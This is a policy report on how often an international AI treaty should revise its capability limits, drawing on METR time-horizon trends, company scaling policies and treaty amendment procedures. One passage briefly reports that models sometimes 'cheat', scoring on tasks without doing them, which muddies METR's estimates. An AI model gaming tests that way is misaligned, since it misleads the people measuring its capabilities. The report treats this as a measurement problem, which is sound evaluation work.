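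METR could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It skipped some because they had been far from the frontier, and others because they were no longer publicly available or needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. It had to reuse the old estimates for models from before 2023, which is why the two figures since 2019 are almost identical. A treaty body should therefore arrange to keep access to old models, because otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the growth rate comes from AI or from a new test.

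Statistical errors can also affect the measured horizons. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve, and the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours in the January table and about 4.9 hours in METR's data file by October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

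A 20% error in one model's horizon has little effect on the estimated growth rate. A doubling time of 88.6 days gives 8.2 doublings in two years. If the newest model's horizon is 20% too high and the oldest one's is correct, the true figure is 7.9 doublings, and the doubling time becomes 92 days (own calculation). Moving the starting year from 2024 to 2023 has a larger effect, changing the doubling time by 42 days.

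### Errors in the human timings

Much of the criticism of METR concerns the people whose task completion times set its scale. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR used a very small and biased sample of these people, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

A bias that affects all models equally does not change the review interval. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues similarly said they were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

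In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

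ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the available data can't rule out this bias. These people's quick times would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The estimated horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the measured growth too slow.

The long tasks are a weak point because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Only the newest models complete many of these tasks, so an error in the estimates doesn't cancel out of the growth rate. If the estimates were twice as long as they should be, and this doubled the measured horizons of the newest models alone, one of the 8.2 doublings measured over two years would be an artefact. The true doubling time would then be 101 days instead of 89 (own calculation).

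Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether one doubling of the time horizon is comparable to another. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

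They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But leading models crossed most of the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in that period may reflect a smaller gain in ability than the same growth would today. The result also matters for the tolerance factor (k), because a fourfold drift from 4 to 16 minutes would have been a small change in what AI could do, whereas one from 4 to 16 hours is probably a large change.

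### Where the test runs out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. If the model completes nearly everything, the data give a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended up to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

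On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating then added to the uncertainty. Models sometimes get the score without doing the task, and METR's staff have to look for such runs and decide how to count them. In June METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between the lowest and highest of these figures equals a year and a half of progress (own calculation).

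One response is to leave the affected models out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does this in its projection, dropping every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it removes the models with the longest horizons and keeps weaker ones released at the same time. The longer a treaty body used it, the more the fitted line would flatten, regardless of the actual rate of progress.

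METR has instead added harder tasks. In November 2026 it published new results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But the new results came more than six months after the warning about the old suite, so a review with a data cut-off in between would have had no reliable horizon for the most capable models.

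Longer tasks wouldn't help for long either. If a new suite could measure horizons of up to 160 hours, ten times the current limit, models that double their horizon every four months would go from the old limit to the new one in 13 months. Timing people on such long tasks is also slow. The human attempts in the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total, and one attempt at each of sixteen 160-hour tasks would take 2,560 hours (own calculations).

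### Whether software tasks can stand for other work

A treaty's list of dangerous capabilities might include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the parties need to know whether other capabilities improve at the same rate.

METR's follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential trends with very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. As with the human timings, a difference in level doesn't matter for a review interval if the growth rate is the same. But growth rates vary too, even within software. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, against 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the human times for the easier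 SWE-bench problems are too short because they are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code.

AISI publishes separate doubling times for cyber work, so the parties don't need to rely on general software tasks for cyberattacks. Software tasks are likely to be a better guide to hacking than to biology anyway. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is easiest to apply where a computer can check the result, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

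METR's November update found the same unevenness within AI research. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on coding tasks could therefore grow quickly while a capability that depends on judgement lags well behind.

Ramez Naam makes this point with data from inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that the horizon for 80% success on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that the real horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending the chart would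 predict.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to the two groups for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a doubling time of about 19 months (own calculations).

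The curve is fitted to only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so the estimate of 19 months could be badly wrong. But the two horizons, which grew in step on METR's tasks, may not do so on real work. If they don't, and the treaty doesn't specify a success rate, the parties could use the same numbers to argue for a review every few months or every few years.

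### A procedure for the treaty body

The treaty body should publish its fitting rules before it sees the data for a review. The rules should state the starting date, the success rate, which models count, how to score cheating and how to treat models above the test's ceiling. It is sensible to fit two windows, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does with one starting in 2019 and another in 2023. If the two estimates start to diverge, the growth rate may be changing. Because both dates were published in advance, nobody can be accused of picking one to suit the result.

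The body should also publish an error interval and state which sources of error it covers. METR resamples tasks and attempts, so its interval reflects chance in which tasks ended up in the suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples models, and notes that its bands leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks. A treaty body can resample both tasks and models. Resampling doesn't catch a mistake in the code or a change in the kind of task, so the body should release enough data for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

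The Epoch Capabilities Index, which is rising by 14 points a year, can serve as a check on the first measure. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months (own calculation).

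These agree with the four-month figure, but the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured, so some agreement was to be expected. It is safer to leave each measure in its own units and check whether both have sped up or slowed down by a similar proportion. To do that, the body needs a good error estimate for each measure. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) aims to provide one for Epoch's index. Success rates on real work could serve as a third check, although OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

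Finally, the body should name a substitute before the main test saturates. If the horizon doubles every four months, new models will reach the test's ceiling eight months after they reach a quarter of it (own calculation), so the quarter mark would be a reasonable point to start running both tests on the same models. METR has proposed one alternative, the "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. The result is a sum of money instead of a pass mark, which leaves more room for growth. So far METR has tried it on a single task, training a small language model as fast as possible, and the six models it tested scored between $0 and $3,300. METR considers the estimate of human costs very uncertain.

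OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, perplexity, or how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* welcomes the idea but points out that it covers only pre-training, and that scores depend on the data and on how a model splits up text. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together though they were released almost three years apart, so a treaty body that had switched to perplexity would have concluded that there was almost nothing to review. Over the same period, METR's horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours.

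## Turning a growth rate into a number of months

To calculate a review interval (T) from a doubling time (D), the parties have to choose a tolerance factor (k) and work out their decision lag (L). The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to agree on k and to make L short enough for the growth rate.

### The formula

A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. When a rule is based on data that are t months old, this factor is the drift.

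Drift is largest on a rule's last day, so the question is how old its data are by then. Suppose one review closes its data at month 0. Its change enters into force at month L and stays in force until the next review's change replaces it. The next review closes its data at month T, and its change enters into force at month T + L. On that day the data behind the old rule are T + L months old. The parties want the drift at that point to be no larger than k:

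2^((T + L)/D) ≤ k

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives T + L ≤ D × log₂(k). The longest interval that satisfies this is:

**T = D × log₂(k) − L**

The term log₂(k) is the number of doublings the parties will accept: one for k = 2, two for k = 4 and three for k = 8. Multiplying it by D gives the time those doublings take. The review interval is that time minus the decision lag.

The timeline below shows one cycle with a doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months), a tolerance factor of 4 and a decision lag of six months (own calculation).

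| Month | Event | Drift since month 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First review closes its data | 1 |
| 6 | First review's rule enters into force | 1.8 |
| 7.6 | Second review closes its data | 2.2 |
| 13.6 | Second review's rule replaces the first | 4.0 |

When the second rule takes effect at month 13.6, the drift drops to 1.8 rather than 1 because the new rule's data are already six months old. Almost half of the available time passes before a rule takes effect.

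If the parties ignored the lag and scheduled reviews 13.6 months apart, each rule would stay in force until its data were 19.6 months old. By then the drift would be 7.4, nearly twice what they had agreed to accept (own calculation).

Capability indexes have no doubling time, so the parties divide the gap they will accept by the index's yearly rise, then subtract the lag. If they accept a gap of half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which leading models cover in about 11.5 months, a six-month lag leaves a review interval of 5.5 months (own calculation).

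### What the measured doubling times allow

Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days for the time horizon, and METR's January 2026 release gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. With a tolerance factor of 4, the formula gives these review intervals in months (own calculations):

| Doubling time | Total time allowed (T + L) | T with a 3-month lag | T with a 6-month lag | T with a 12-month lag |
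|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 13.6 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 131 days | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 | none |
| 89 days | 5.8 | 2.8 | none | none |

"None" means that the result is negative. With a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon grows slightly more than fourfold in six months, so a rule that takes six months to adopt exceeds its tolerance on the day it enters into force. More frequent reviews can't fix this, because even weekly meetings would produce rules that were six months behind. The parties have to decide faster, accept more drift, or build the expected growth into the rule beforehand, as an indexed threshold does.

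An interval of 2.6 months with a six-month lag is possible but awkward. Two more reviews would have closed their data before the first review's rule entered into force, and delegates would already be negotiating the third version of the limit. If the parties want each change to be in force before they start on the next, the interval T has to be at least as long as the lag L. With a tolerance factor of 4 and a six-month lag, that requires a doubling time of at least six months (own calculation). Of the three doubling times, only 207 days is long enough.

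The lag also magnifies errors in the growth rate. If the doubling time falls by 37%, from 207 to 131 days, the review interval falls by two-thirds, from 7.6 to 2.6 months, because the six months for the decision stay fixed. Disagreement over k has a limited effect, since doubling k adds one doubling time to the interval. Going from 4 to 8 adds 6.8 months at the slowest growth rate and 2.9 at the fastest (own calculations).

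For a limit on training compute, D comes from algorithmic progress instead. With the same tolerance and lag, the interval is 9.1 months if progress is 3 times a year and 3.3 months if it is 6 times a year. At 16 times a year the interval is zero, because the lag takes up all of the time (own calculations).

### The tolerance implied by three years

The parties can also start from an interval and calculate how much drift it allows, using k = 2^((T + L)/D). The table shows the results for a review every three years, the interval in the MIRI draft (own calculations). The last column multiplies a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, by the growth without lag, and assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

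| Doubling time | Growth in three years, no lag | Growth with a 6-month lag | A 12-hour horizon after three years, no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 39 times | 72 times | 3 months of full-time work |
| 131 days | 330 times | 870 times | 2 years |
| 89 days | 5,300 times | 22,000 times | 32 years |

Nobody has measured horizons anywhere near that long, and the trend could break well before then. The MIRI draft doesn't rely on its three-yearly conference alone. If a treaty relied only on such a conference and didn't slow progress, the drift between reviews would be at least 39-fold, even at the slowest of the three rates.

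### The growth-based rules that AI companies tried

AI companies have used something close to a tolerance factor in their own safety policies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

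The fourfold step is the growth allowed between one test and the next. The policy also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that the tests should give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level that worried the company. This buffer, rather than the step, corresponds to the tolerance factor k. A model could grow fourfold between tests and another 1.5-fold (6 divided by 4) while staff ran the tests and decided what to do. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the step so that training could continue safely during the evaluations.

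The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used a larger step. The company was "aiming" to test its models every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design the tests so that a model would pass them, triggering a warning, before it came within a factor of six of a critical capability level. The guaranteed buffer was therefore no larger than the step, so a model that narrowly failed one test could reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time for a decision. The time the company would have depended on how far before the sixfold mark the tests triggered a warning.

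The compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes log 4 divided by log 15, or 0.51 years, which is a little over six months. The remaining 1.5-fold increase takes 1.8 months, and Google DeepMind's sixfold step takes 7.9 months (own calculations).

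The time a fourfold step takes depends on the growth rate. If algorithmic progress is 6-fold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and the step takes 4.9 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, for combined growth of 9-fold. At that rate the step takes 7.6 months. In the same example, doubling the pace of progress means 81-fold growth in a year, which would shorten the step to 3.8 months (own calculations).

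In October 2024 Anthropic extended its calendar limit from three months to six, which is about how long 15-fold annual growth takes to reach fourfold. Its published reason was the time needed for testing, not this calculation. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. It says the delay had let staff improve the tests, and that it chose a longer interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

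On the same page, Anthropic acknowledges that in one area of risk it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. If a company can't tell how far its own model is from a dangerous capability, a treaty body will have at least as much trouble doing so for other companies' models.

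Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had the fourfold trigger. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no more precise metric for their effect. It planned to infer effective compute from a model's performance on data about subjects such as coding and science, but called this an open research question.

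By July 2026 Anthropic had moved to a schedule based on the calendar and on judgement. Its policy then called for a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also called for a separate analysis when the company released a model "significantly more capable" than those it had already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use posed significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The clause does not define "significantly" as a multiple. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, came out under this policy. Google DeepMind has also revised its framework, with three updates between the original of May 2024 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version.

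Treaty parties can't simply adopt the companies' numbers. A company knows when its model has grown fourfold and can test it then, but governments have to schedule a conference well ahead, so they need a forecast. A company can also stop the growth while it decides. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model set off the alarm before the necessary safeguards were ready. Even a treaty that bans large training runs can't easily pause the improvement of training methods around the world while delegates negotiate.

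### Choosing the tolerance factor

A tolerance factor is meaningful only if the parties specify what it multiplies. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, a fourfold increase in effective compute raises a model's capability score by 0.23 units, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A fourfold increase in time horizon is about a third of the distance between the same two models, measured in doublings (own calculations). Negotiators who took a factor of 4 from a company's policy on effective compute and applied it to time horizons would therefore accept a larger change in capability than the company did.

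One way to choose k is to work back from the worst outcome the parties would accept. The MIRI draft, for example, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much compute, and Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120B at about five times. If the parties would accept models as capable as these but nothing stronger, they could set k at 4 or 5. By the time the limit had drifted that far, a developer who obeyed it could roughly match those two models. This is only an illustration, since Scher and colleagues do not derive a tolerance from these models, but it ties k to two systems that negotiators can try out.

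Measurement error sets a lower limit on useful values of k. In its January 2026 release, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, a more than fourfold range. If k were 2, chance error in testing one model could easily lead a treaty body to misjudge whether the limit was outdated. A trend fitted to many models is steadier, but the parties would still struggle to show that a twofold drift had happened.

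The right value of k may also fall as AI approaches dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first policy suggested testing after every twofold increase in effective compute once models reached higher risk levels. At 15-fold growth a year, a twofold increase takes about three months (own calculation). The 2025 version let the responsible executive allow less than the usual fourfold growth if a model was just below a threshold. A treaty could similarly start with a large k and lower it when tests show that models are approaching a listed capability, though the parties would have to agree on what counts as approaching.

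Finally, the parties have to consider L when they choose k. The drift during the decision is 2^(L/D), and no schedule works unless k is larger than that. With a six-month lag, k must exceed 1.8 at a doubling time of 207 days, 2.6 at 131 days and 4.2 at 89 days (own calculations). Governments with a slow procedure will be tempted to declare whatever drift it causes tolerable. They may have no alternative in the short run, but they should present this value of k as a limit of the procedure, not a finding about safety.

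### Is the tolerance factor just politics?

A sceptical diplomat might say that the choice of k is a political judgement. States that want frequent reviews would argue for 2, those that want to be left alone would argue for 20, and the formula would make the winning value look scientific.

This is right about k, since measurements can't determine how much risk the parties should accept. But proposing an interval without stating k involves the same judgement, and nobody has to defend it. A government that proposes a review every three years, and believes the 131-day doubling time, is accepting 330-fold growth between reviews. It may have good reasons, such as confidence in other parts of the treaty, but the other parties can't ask for them if they only see "three years".

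If a treaty fixes only the review interval, the drift that the parties accept can also change without a decision by them. With yearly reviews and no lag, they accept a drift of 3.4 at a doubling time of 207 days. If the doubling time falls to 89 days, they accept a drift of 17 under the same clause (own calculations). If the treaty fixes k instead, faster growth shortens the interval and the accepted drift stays the same.

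A better objection is that vagueness makes treaties easier to sign. A government that expects dangerous AI within two years and one that considers the subject overblown may both accept yearly reviews. They would never agree on a value of k, and arguing about it could undo their agreement on the interval. The formula is still useful because each government can privately calculate what it is being asked to accept. Whether the parties should publish k therefore depends on the negotiation, but the officials preparing for it need to know the value either way.

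### How long treaty decisions take

The six-month lag in these examples is optimistic. Several treaties have procedures for changing technical rules without a full amendment, and even these usually take longer than six months.

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that wants a technical change sends its proposal to the head of the treaty's organisation, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved. It normally enters into force 180 days after the parties are notified of the approval. The periods of 90, 90 and 180 days add up to about a year.

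An objection sends the proposal to the full conference, which takes longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding a group of nerve agents known as Novichoks to the convention's list in October 2018. The council recommended the change in January 2019, the conference adopted it that November, and it entered into force in June 2020. The process took 20 months, even though a Novichok had been used in an attack in England in 2018 and the case for listing the group was clear.

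The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties adjust the phase-out schedule for chemicals it already covers. Under Article 2, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties try to reach consensus but can vote if they fail, and the result binds all parties, including those who voted against it. An adjustment normally enters into force six months after the parties receive formal notice, so the whole process takes at least about a year from the time the proposal is circulated.

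Most technical amendments to the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) main safety treaty, the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), take effect by tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its committee considers it. After adoption, governments normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment enters into force six months after that period ends, unless objections come from more than a third of the governments or from governments that together hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The process takes at least two years, and normally three.

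| Procedure | Minimum or standard lag | T left at D = 207 days and k = 4 | Drift during the lag at D = 207 days | Drift during the lag at D = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change without objection | 12 months | 1.8 months | 3.3 | 17 |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | 12 months | 1.6 months | 3.4 | 17 |
| SOLAS, tacit acceptance with the shortest period | 24 months | none | 12 | 300 |

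The figures in the table were calculated for this report, using 360 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention. With a tolerance factor of 4 and a doubling time of 131 or 89 days, none of the three procedures, which diplomats regard as the fast routes, leaves any time for a review interval.

### Time to measure and negotiate

The real lag is longer still, because the periods in these treaties run from the date of a proposal, whereas L runs from the data cut-off. Between those dates, experts have to test the models, fit the trend and write up the results, and governments have to decide what to propose.

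Company policies suggest a minimum for the lag. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed "about a month" to test a model and reach a decision, and the company had full access to the model and nobody to negotiate with. Under its 2026 policy, a risk report must cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and the company asks any outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. A treaty body could adopt similar deadlines, but international assessments are usually slower. The Montreal Protocol gives its expert panels up to a year to report. If an AI treaty allowed one month for measurement and one for outside review, then followed the protocol's procedure for adjustments, its lag would be at least 14 months. This is longer than the 13.6 months that the slowest doubling time allows with a tolerance of 4 (own calculation).

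The first cycle is likely to be the worst, because states have to ratify the treaty before any rule applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. A time horizon that doubles every 207 days would grow about 190-fold in that time (own calculation). Scher and colleagues warn that models trained at their proposed limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time the agreement takes effect. They would let the parties modify the thresholds during the negotiations or afterwards. The parties could also agree to update the numbers with recent data on the day the treaty enters into force, instead of waiting a full interval for the first review.

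After that, the parties can cut the lag by requiring fewer governments to agree. Scher and colleagues would start with an Executive Council of just the United States and China, partly because a treaty is easiest to modify when few parties have to consent. But other members would have to obey limits they had no vote on, and some might refuse to join.

The parties can also shorten the wait between adoption and entry into force. The long waits in older treaties give shipowners time to refit vessels, which may take years, and chemical plants time to change their processes. Lowering a limit on training compute directly affects far fewer organisations, and most could probably stop planning an oversized training run within weeks. Governments that have to change their domestic law each time would still need longer, unless that law refers to the treaty's current limit.

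Suppose the parties cut the whole process to four months, with one for measurement, one for outside review and two for negotiation, and brought each change into force on adoption. With a tolerance factor of 4, the review interval would be 9.6 months at a doubling time of 207 days, 4.6 months at 131 days and 1.8 months at 89 days (own calculations). At 89 days, the parties would start a new review about every eight weeks and have two or three under way at any time.

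## Weighing the cost of frequent sessions

The tolerance formula gives the longest interval that keeps drift within an agreed limit, but it leaves out the cost of the reviews. Weekly sessions would keep the rules from falling far behind, but the parties have to compare the cost of each extra session with the harm of keeping an outdated rule for longer.

### What a session costs

Expense is probably the smallest drawback of frequent sessions. If 150 governments each sent three people for four weeks, at $700 per person per day for pay, travel and lodging, a session would cost about $9 million (own calculation, with assumed figures), plus interpreters and a secretariat. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 500 staff and a budget of more than €70 million a year, but most of that goes on inspections and routine work.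 The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, agreed in 2022 to enlarge their support unit from three posts to four.

Frequent reviews would take up more of diplomats' scarce time. An NPT review conference lasts four weeks, and the parties hold three preparatory sessions of about two weeks each in the years before it, for a total of about ten weeks of meetings every five years. A yearly review in the same format would take about ten weeks every year.

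Frequent meetings can keep less well-resourced countries away, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo on organising the AI summits that governments have held since 2023. A large foreign ministry could assign a team to a treaty's review sessions, but a small one may have a single diplomat in Geneva who also covers trade and health. Countries that stayed away would still have to obey the limits that the others revised.

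Reviews also need preparation. A board of 25 scientists reports to each review of the Chemical Weapons Convention on how the relevant science has changed. If an AI treaty held reviews every five months, a board like this would have to start its next report before ministers had dealt with the last one. Velasco and colleagues similarly argue that AI summits risk becoming repetitive and empty without enough time to carry out old commitments and prepare new ones.

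A session also gives governments a chance to reopen a bargain. On the last day of the 2001 review of the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had been negotiating inspections, and the conference adjourned for a year. If governments renegotiated an AI treaty's compute limit twice a year, a dissatisfied government would have many such chances.

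Frequent reviews would make it harder for AI companies to plan. If reviews came every five months, a nine-month training run, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense, would span at least one review. The developer could not be sure at the start that the run would still be legal at the end. The parties could remove most of this uncertainty by holding each run to the limit in force when it began, but some runs could then continue under an outdated limit for up to nine months after it was replaced.

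But a fixed date can also push people to act. Velasco and colleagues credit the regular timing of the AI summits with turning early discussions into firm commitments. At the 2024 Seoul summit, for instance, governments got AI companies to promise to present their risk management frameworks at the next summit, in Paris. The choice of interval should therefore depend on the burden of frequent sessions minus benefits of this kind.

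### The square-root rule

The simplest way to weigh the cost of sessions against the harm from outdated rules is to assume that monthly harm is proportional to the number of doublings since the last review. A rule two doublings out of date then does twice as much harm per month as a rule one doubling out of date. Let c be the cost of one session and h the monthly harm per doubling.

With one session every T months, sessions cost c/T per month. Ignoring the decision lag for now, drift starts at zero doublings after a review and reaches T/D by the next, so it averages T/(2D). The total cost per month is therefore:

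c/T + hT/(2D)

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that c/T² equals h/(2D). Solving for T gives:

**T = √(2cD/h)**

Only the ratio c/h matters, so the parties do not need to estimate c and h separately. The ratio is measured in months. If it is 3, one session is as burdensome as three months under a rule that is one doubling out of date.

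With a doubling time of 7 months, close to METR's original estimate for the time horizon, the best review interval is 6.5 months if c/h is 3 and 13 months if c/h is 12. With a doubling time of 4 months, closer to recent estimates, these intervals fall to 4.9 and 9.8 months (own calculations).

Under the square-root rule, halving the doubling time shortens the interval by only about 30%. Under the tolerance formula, it halves the interval if there is no lag and shortens it by more than half if there is one. This is because the tolerance formula holds the accepted drift constant, whereas the square-root rule lets it rise when limiting it costs more. If c/h is 12, the parties accept a 3.6-fold drift by the end of each interval when the doubling time is 7 months, and a 5.5-fold drift when it is 4 months (own calculation).

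The decision lag does not affect the best interval in this version, because it adds hL/D to the monthly cost whatever the value of T. Shortening the lag would still be worthwhile.

The rule can also run backwards, from a proposed interval to the ratio that would justify it, which is T²/(2D).

| Interval | c/h that would justify it at D = 7 months | At D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 months | 18 months |
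| 3 years | 93 months | 162 months |
| 5 years | 257 months | 450 months |

By our calculations, even at the slower growth rate, a review every three years is the least burdensome option only if one session is as great a burden as almost eight years under a rule that is one doubling out of date. That is implausible for a conference that takes a few million dollars and a few weeks of diplomats' time. It would be more plausible if the parties could change the limit between conferences, as the MIRI draft allows.

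A serious weakness of this method is that nobody knows c/h. The ratio compares officials' time with the risk of a disaster, and governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about the ratio by orders of magnitude. Errors in c/h have a smaller effect on the interval, however, because the best interval is proportional to the square root of c/h. If the parties put c/h at four times its true value, their interval will be twice the best one, and their total cost will be 25% above the minimum. An interval 50% too long raises the total cost by only 8% (own calculations).

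For governments that expect outdated rules to lead to a catastrophe, h is so large that the formula gives an interval of weeks or days. These governments can ignore the cost of sessions, and the shortest workable interval then depends on how fast experts can measure AI progress and governments can decide.

### When harm accelerates

The assumption that each doubling adds the same harm is convenient but perhaps too optimistic, since a small gain in capability can add a lot of danger.

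Suppose instead that the monthly harm is a × (drift − 1), where a is the harm when the rule is one doubling out of date. The harm is then zero for a fresh rule, a after one doubling, 3a after two and 7a after three. Write g for ln 2/D, the continuous growth rate, so that drift after t months is e^(gt). Adding up the harm over an interval and dividing by its length gives a monthly cost of:

c/T + a(e^(gT) − 1)/(gT) − a

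Setting the slope to zero and writing u for gT leads to this condition for the best interval:

(u − 1)e^u + 1 = cg/a

No neat formula gives u, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error, and T is then u/g. When u is small, the left side is close to u²/2, so the square-root formula approximately holds again. When u is large, e^u dominates, so even a big rise in cg/a raises u only slightly, and T is nearly proportional to the doubling time.

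At plausible costs, the shift is modest. Halving the doubling time from 7 to 3.5 months shortens the interval by 34% if c/a is 3, by 36% if it is 12, and by only 40% even if it is 120 (own calculations).

The decision lag has a much bigger effect. When harm accelerates, a lag of L multiplies a by 2^(L/D), where D is the doubling time, because each rule is already outdated on the day it takes effect and every further doubling starts from a higher level. Faster growth makes this multiplier larger. With a six-month lag, halving the doubling time from 7 to 3.5 months shortens the interval almost proportionally, by 48%, whether c/a is 3 or 12 (own calculation).

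| How harm grows | Cost ratio (c/h or c/a) | Best T at D = 7 months | Best T at D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm for each doubling | 3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Same harm for each doubling | 12 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| Accelerating, no lag | 3 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating, no lag | 12 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Accelerating, 6-month lag | 3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Accelerating, 6-month lag | 12 | 8.6 | 5.1 |

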